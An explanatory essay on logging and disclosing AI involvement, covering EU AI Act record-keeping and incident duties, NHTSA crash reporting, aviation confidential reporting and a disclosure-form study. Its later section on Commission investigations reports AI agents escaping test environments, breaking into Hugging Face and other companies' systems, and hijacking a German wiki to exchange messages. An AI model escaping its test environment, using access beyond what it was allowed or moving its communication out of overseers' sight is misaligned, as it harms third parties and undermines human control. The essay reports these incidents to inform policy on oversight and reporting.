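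Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This duty has not started yet. Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The high-risk rules were due to begin in August 2026, before an amendment delayed them.

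BAUER GROUP's draft compliance guide, *Record-Keeping*, explains that organisations using high-risk systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months. It also lists minimum contents, including the start and end of each use and the people who oversaw it. The Act requires those contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, while other high-risk systems must log whatever makes their operation traceable. Six months may be too short for a criminal case or a flaw that is discovered slowly. Writing ordinary software is not on the high-risk list, so Article 12 would not normally apply to a coding agent such as Amazon's Kiro.

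### Recording which lines AI wrote

A trailer such as "Assisted-by" covers a whole commit, even if AI wrote only ten of its 300 lines. Newer formats record where individual lines came from. Agent Trace, a draft standard that the code-editor company Cursor published in January 2026, links ranges of lines to the model and the conversation that produced them. It can label a range as human, AI, mixed or unknown. Git AI, an open-source tool, stores similar information in Git "notes", which developers can attach to a commit without changing its identifier.

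If a model turned out to mishandle passwords, an investigator could use such records to find the lines it wrote and the requests behind them. But the coding tool has to report its lines as it writes them, and later edits have to preserve the link between those lines and their records. Git also doesn't copy notes by default when someone downloads a project. *Agent or Human?* recommends that agents record their role in signed metadata that survives editing and the squashing of commits.

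### The 30-second rule for car crashes

These formats show what AI did, but someone still has to decide which incidents to report. For car crashes, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) leaves companies little room to base that decision on their own opinion of the cause. A company must report a serious crash if driver assistance or automated driving was active at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts.

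Suppose a car steers itself towards a parked lorry and hands control back to the driver two seconds before impact. The company could truthfully say that the driver was in control when the car crashed, but it would still have to report the crash. It must do so within five days of learning of a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing. Late or false reports can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

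NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that under the older reporting rules, manufacturers had to report deaths only if somebody alleged a defect, and the reports did not identify cars with these driving systems. If everyone blamed the driver, the regulator might never learn that driver assistance had been on. The present order took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue. In spring 2026, NHTSA sought approval to continue collecting the reports.

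The reports have led to investigations. In September 2026, NHTSA began examining devices from comma.ai, which add driver assistance to existing cars, after five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles. The agency learned of the crashes from these reports, a customer's complaint and the police (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). In its report on a fatal crash in Louisiana, comma.ai said that the device seemed to have been running someone else's software. If companies had to report only crashes they were to blame for, comma.ai might have left this one out for that reason. The actual rule required it to report the crash and let it add its explanation, which investigators can now check.

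Companies could use a similar rule for software by recording every serious outage that happens within 24 hours of an AI agent changing the affected system. Engineers would not have to agree on the cause first. A time window works less well for security flaws, which can stay hidden for years. Incident reports alone can't show whether AI makes a system safer, because that requires counting the drives or software changes that went well.

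Companies can still report late or wrongly. NHTSA found that Tesla had submitted several reports months after the crashes. According to Claims Journal (2025), Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. NHTSA also says on its data page that companies sometimes confused driver assistance with automated driving, so even a simple field needs checking.

### When the company under investigation holds the log

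In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked car in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Electrek (2025) reports that within about three minutes the car sent video and other crash data to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Tesla later said it could not find the data.

According to the Washington Post, as quoted by FlowingData (2025), lawyers for the victims then took a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents to a hacker. Within minutes, the hacker found the data, which had been marked for deletion, and proof that Tesla had received it. This shows that Tesla once had the data, but it doesn't by itself show that the people who denied it were lying. In August 2025, a jury ordered Tesla to pay $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability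 in Crash Case* (2025).

The car made its record automatically, as it should, but outsiders could not get the record from the company and recovered it partly by luck. An independent copy would have helped. A company that doesn't want to share private data could instead send a digital fingerprint of each day's log to an outside body. Any later change to the log would then be detectable, though the fingerprint could not reveal events the company never logged or restore a log it deleted.

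The amended AI Act lets the EU's AI Office inspect companies, copy their records and order them to preserve data. These powers apply mainly to products whose maker also developed the underlying model, and a preservation order can't recover data a company has already deleted.

### What automatic logs miss

Work often passes through several tools. An engineer may ask a chatbot for a function, paste it into a code editor and let an agent test it. The chatbot's log contains the function but doesn't show where it went, and the editor may record only that a person pasted some text. Both logs can be accurate, yet neither shows AI's full role. An investigator with both logs might match them by time and wording, but would first have to know that the chatbot was involved.

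People can also run downloadable models on their own computers. Then no outside provider has a log, and whoever controls the computer decides whether to keep one. A company can require logging on its own machines, but a journal or an open-source project can't inspect a contributor's laptop.

Automatic records can also overstate AI involvement. According to *Agent or Human?*, Microsoft changed the Visual Studio Code editor's default for naming Copilot as a co-author three releases in a row. If an editor credits Copilot on commits that Copilot did not help with, investigators may blame AI for human mistakes, and researchers may mistake a changed setting for a sudden rise in AI use. A log of specific actions avoids these errors better than a credit added to every commit.

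Detailed logs also let employers watch their staff. Prompts can reveal what an employee doesn't know, how long a task took and whom they complained about. A manager who receives prompts for incident investigations may be tempted to use them in performance reviews. Employees who expect this may move their questions to a private phone, so the AI use they most want to hide won't be logged. Employers can reduce the risk of such monitoring by logging what agents do to important systems, rather than every question an employee asks, and by letting only incident investigators read any prompts that are kept.

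## Which rules lead people to report AI involvement?

Automatic logs can't capture AI use on a private phone or laptop, so records of that use depend on whether people are willing to disclose it. Rules can influence them by changing what they lose by disclosing it, how likely they are to be caught hiding it, or what they lose if they are caught.

An organisation can forbid AI and punish anyone who uses it. It can allow AI but punish people who hide it. It can hold a person responsible for the result and never ask about AI. It can also collect confidential reports and promise not to punish the people who send them. Open-source projects offer examples of the first three, and *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) quotes many of their policies.

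| Approach | Cost of disclosing | Chance of discovery | Cost of being caught | Likely effect on the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish AI use | High, because an admission brings the punishment | Low unless someone supervises the work | High | Some people give up AI and others hide it |
| Allow AI but punish concealment | Mainly lost reputation | Low without logs or spot checks | High | More disclosure, if people expect checks |
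| Hold a person responsible and don't ask | Little, since nobody has to disclose | Hardly matters | None for staying silent | Few lies, but little information |
| Collect confidential, protected reports | Low | Higher if colleagues report the same event | Depends on whether reporting is compulsory | Detailed reports that the public can't read |

A ban gives people the least reason to report AI use. If the penalty is the same for admitting it as for being caught, a self-interested person who has used AI does better by hiding it unless discovery is certain. A ban can still make sense where nobody should use AI at all, as in some exams, but the organisers then have to supervise the work rather than rely on declarations.

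If a rule punishes hiding AI use but not the use itself, disclosure becomes the better choice at a lower risk of being caught than if both were punished. Electron, a toolkit for building desktop programs, promises contributors that disclosure "is not used to police tool usage". But no policy can stop a reviewer from privately thinking less of a contributor who discloses AI use, and threatening people who hide it achieves little if nobody can catch them.

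ClickHouse, a database project, calls AI "a normal developer's tool" and doesn't require disclosure, which removes most of the reason to lie about using it. If a project also holds contributors responsible for every line, they have to answer for AI's mistakes as well as their own. But someone who later needs to find all the code from one faulty model will have no disclosures to search, and will have to rely on the coding tools' logs, if any were kept.

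Nobody appears to have tested the four approaches against each other. The best evidence on protected reporting comes from aviation, which has used it for half a century.

### Protected reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by a director at Denmark's aviation regulator, the crash led to the first American reporting system.

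The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, at first collected safety reports itself. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA took over what is now the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots the FAA has found to have broken its rules in the previous five years.

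A pilot gains most from this offer when a controller or another crew may have noticed the mistake. Pilots would have less reason to report if the FAA never punished anyone, so the system doesn't replace enforcement. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year, but there is no good estimate of how many people would have reported without the offer.

Denmark is a better test because it changed the rules of an existing system. In 1997 its regulator had to release the contents of incident reports under the country's freedom of information law. Airlines objected, and Christensen writes that half as many reports were filed in 1998 as in 1996. Parliament then unanimously passed a new law, which took effect in August 2001. It made reporting compulsory and barred the authorities from releasing reports or prosecuting people based on what they had reported. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety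 Reporting in Denmark*, breaking the confidentiality guarantee is an offence.

Reports of operational problems in flight rose by more than 75% over the next two years, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About 2,500 (69%) were flight reports, which suggests that the old system had produced at most about 1,400 a year. Roughly 870 (24%) concerned air traffic control, including many incidents of kinds nobody had reported before. The total averaged about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

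It is unclear how much of the increase was due to protection, because Denmark also made it illegal not to report and added new types of report. Reporting may also have been unusually low before the law because of what happened in 1997. The earlier fall in reporting is easier to interpret because the main change then was that outsiders could read the reports.

Something similar happened in the Netherlands after prosecutors took three air traffic controllers to court. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. The court found the controllers partly to blame but did not punish them. The aviation journalist Julian Moxon writes that controllers' incident reports then fell by 50%. The prosecution apparently made their colleagues more cautious about reporting, even though it ended without a penalty.

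### More reports and fewer accidents

Reports can rise even when mistakes fall. Suppose pilots make 1,000 mistakes a year and report 10% of them, so the regulator receives 100 reports. After a new law, they report 30%, and the regulator uses the information to cut mistakes to 800 a year. It now receives 240 reports. Someone who counted only reports would think flying had become more than twice as dangerous.

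Denmark's figures for runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person enters a runway without permission, may show this. The regulator ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Reports from private aviation rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to nine by 2006. Pilots may have reported more at first because the campaign taught them what to look for, and later had fewer incidents to report. The later fall could also mean that they lost interest in reporting, but the total for all types of report stayed steady, which makes that less likely.

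Published counts of AI incidents need the same caution. If one company reports 50 incidents and its competitor reports five, the first may be looking harder for them. Punishing companies for high counts would discourage them from looking.

### Where the comparison with AI use fails

Pilots report unusual events that everyone wants to prevent, but using AI is routine and often useful, and investigators need to know about it even when the work turned out well. Reports of AI failures alone would help people learn from those failures, but they wouldn't identify the other work that the same model produced.

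Pilots also share the danger, because they may die in the next crash, while a columnist who hides a chatbot's role in an article risks little. And a flight leaves radar tracks, recordings and witnesses, but someone who retypes a chatbot's answer may leave no evidence that others can find.

Immunity can't remove every penalty for disclosing AI use. A journal can promise not to reject a paper because of AI, but it can't stop readers from trusting the paper less. In patent law, an applicant who admits that AI conceived an invention has no right to the patent, even with immunity from prosecution.

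The aviation model fits AI incidents much better than ordinary AI use. An engineer who caused an outage by following a chatbot's bad advice is in nearly the same position as a pilot who misread an instruction. If engineers at ten companies could report such outages confidentially to a body with no power over them, that body might notice that the bad advice in all ten cases came from the same AI model.

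### Asking everyone the same questions

Besides fear, Christensen says reporting depends on whether people recognise that something is reportable, know the system and find it easy to use. A short form can help. If it asks everyone the same specific questions, honest people don't have to guess what counts, and filling it in doesn't single anyone out as an AI user. Nondisclosure also becomes easier to interpret, because someone who answers "no" to a clear question can't easily claim to have misunderstood it.

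Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, tested DAISY, a form of this kind for researchers. Researchers rate how much AI helped with brainstorming, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and tables, and language editing, choosing none, low, medium or high for each, and can add details. They also list the tools and versions they used, what data they gave the tools, and how a person checked the output. DAISY then generates a disclosure statement that they can edit.

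In the study, 31 academics each picked a paper they had helped write. They first wrote a statement without help, then generated one with DAISY, and finally edited that one. Ahmetoglu and colleagues scored each version on whether it gave six pieces of information.

| Information in the statement | Written without help | Generated by DAISY |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the tool | 48% | 81% |
| Version | 19% | 42% |
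| Where in the paper the authors used AI | 16% | 81% |
| Purpose | 77% | 84% |
| Extent of AI's role | 13% | 74% |
| Authors take responsibility | 16% | 81% |
| Average score out of 6 | 1.90 | 4.42 |

Some of this improvement was almost guaranteed, because the form's questions cover the information on the checklist. Participants also all used DAISY second, after they had already thought about their AI use once. But one participant's statements suggest that the questions also led people to disclose additional uses of AI. This author, writing without help, reported using ChatGPT for grammar edits, then added with DAISY that AI had also drafted or rewritten some text and produced or revised several figures or tables. Another participant had seen no need for a disclosure until the form made them think again about translation tools and grammar checkers.

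Authors rated their comfort with using the statements at 6.7 out of 10 when they wrote them without help, 7.2 for the generated version and 8.0 after editing. These differences weren't statistically significant, so the study gives no sign that being more specific made authors uneasy, although 31 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. It also can't show that forms make people more honest, because the participants were practising and had nothing to lose. An author who wants to hide something can choose "none" on a form as easily as leave out a sentence.

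The form would probably work better if authors filled it in while they worked. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tried to remember, a week later, whether they or an AI system had written particular sentences. They often got it wrong, especially when they had worked on a text with AI.

### Degrees of involvement and two levels of access

People who used AI lightly have less to lose by disclosing it if they can report how much they used it, because readers won't assume that AI wrote everything. But scales also let people understate their use. "Low" and "medium" mean different things to different authors, and one DAISY participant worried about how reviewers would interpret a word such as "few". Factual questions, such as whether AI wrote any of the analysis code, make understatement harder because an author would have to lie rather than choose a milder word.

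An organisation can also reduce the risk of embarrassment by keeping a detailed private record and publishing only a short label. A journal could print "AI assisted with text and code" and keep the model versions and prompts for its editors and any later investigation. A software project could use the kernel's "Assisted-by: LLM" trailer in public while the contributor's employer stored the name of the model. Investigators could still use the private records to trace a faulty model.

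This works only if the private record survives and stays private. If a court can obtain it or a journalist can request it, people will write it as if it were public, as Danish pilots may have done after 1997. Somebody independent also needs to check some of the private records against the labels, or a label could read "assisted" whatever the record contained.

### Laws on reporting serious AI incidents

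A few governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents. In July 2025 China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions with such rules for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed its own law, SB 53, that September, and it took effect in January 2026.

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 covers companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes its requirement to report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report to national authorities. It was due to apply from August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet because the high-risk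 rules won't start until December 2027 at the earliest.

| | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations |
| Trigger | A "serious incident": death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | The same | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control or stolen model weights that lead to death or injury |
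| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days, or less for deaths and the gravest cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Who sees the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Protection for the company | A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but there is no immunity | No immunity | Exempt from public records requests, but no immunity |

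California's definition of a critical safety incident also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A model that broke into another company without hurting anyone would probably not meet the other parts of the definition. The state will publish anonymised summaries of the reports from 2027, much as Denmark does for aviation.

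California and the EU both protect employees more than companies. California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger, and requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The European Commission has launched a tool for whistleblowers, and Fortune (2026) reports that it is adding 38 people to the AI Office.

The Danish law allowed reports to be used only to improve safety. The European Commission wants reports under Article 73 to reveal risks early but also to "ensure accountability". A company that files one therefore helps the regulator learn but may also give it evidence for a fine. None of the three duties covers ordinary AI involvement, so they would not have required anyone to report the invented books in the Chicago Sun-Times or the AI tool's advice that led to Amazon's outage.

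### The Commission's planned investigations

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the European Commission began talks with both companies that month.

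On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

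The EU AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were testing their models at the time. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the law extends that far. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported.

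The case for enforcement rests partly on what OpenAI knew beforehand. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the company saw models escaping from their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or didn't act on. If a company could avoid any penalty by disclosing a breach, it could run a dangerous test and let outsiders bear the damage.

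OpenAI also filed no incident report after its agents targeted RubyGems, an online library of software packages, in May, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers revealed the activity in September. OpenAI said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. The Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report, so OpenAI may have read the law narrowly rather than concealed the incident.

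Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI hadn't reported it, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed that it had, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The spokesperson wouldn't say when the report arrived, so OpenAI may have filed it only after the incident became public.

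Enforcement may make other companies less candid. A developer whose agents broke into another system without anyone noticing can see that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents and now face possible fines. The Danish and Dutch figures suggest that people notice such examples and respond quickly. AI companies have less freedom to stay silent than the Danish pilots of the 1990s, because the law requires them to report serious incidents and victims may discover a break-in themselves. But companies still choose how hard to look for incidents, how to classify them and how much detail to give.

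Cooperation has brought companies some benefit. The Commission left some developers out of its first formal requests because it was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic later received requests even though both had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

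The Commission could punish the careless testing and still reward the disclosure by promising a smaller fine to companies that report promptly. Suppose a company that hides an incident has a 30% chance of discovery and would then pay the maximum fine of 3% of sales. Its expected fine is 0.9% of sales, so reporting is cheaper only if it brings a fine below that. The Commission already makes such an offer to cartels, where the first company to confess can escape the fine entirely. The AI Act sets no comparable discount, so a company deciding whether to report can't know how much reporting would reduce its fine.

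### Objections to protection and to universal disclosure

Protecting people who report mistakes can also shelter negligence, so aviation regulators try to exclude the worst conduct. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, says that protection doesn't cover people who intentionally break the rules or who seriously neglect their duties by ignoring an obvious risk. It is difficult to decide where an honest mistake ends and serious neglect begins. OpenAI's decision to continue its evaluation in May could be an error of judgement or the neglect of an obvious risk, and a regulator would need the company's internal records to tell which.

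There is also less reason to protect a company than an employee. A controller who reports a mistake risks their career and gained nothing from the mistake, whereas a company may profit from testing its models quickly and cheaply. A law could protect an engineer who reports a breach and still let the regulator use other evidence to fine the employer.

Confidentiality can deprive people of information they need. If AI wrote a false confession into a police report, the accused person needs the draft, and a confidential note to a safety agency wouldn't help them. Patients and newspaper readers may also have a right to know how AI affected what they were given. Denmark's experience in 1997 shows that a regulator can receive far fewer reports if they are published, but that doesn't justify keeping every record secret. A hospital could report an AI error confidentially so that others can learn from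 it, and still have to tell the patient it harmed.

Universal disclosure may become an empty formality. Researchers already copy each other's AI statements, and a form that generates the wording will make the statements even more alike. Readers would learn little from a label on nearly every article. An investigator could still use a routine record if it named the model and version, just as a hospital can use batch numbers that no patient reads. The greater danger is that people will stop answering carefully when nobody looks at the answers. An organisation could guard against this by asking only questions whose answers it would use and comparing a random sample of answers with drafts or logs.
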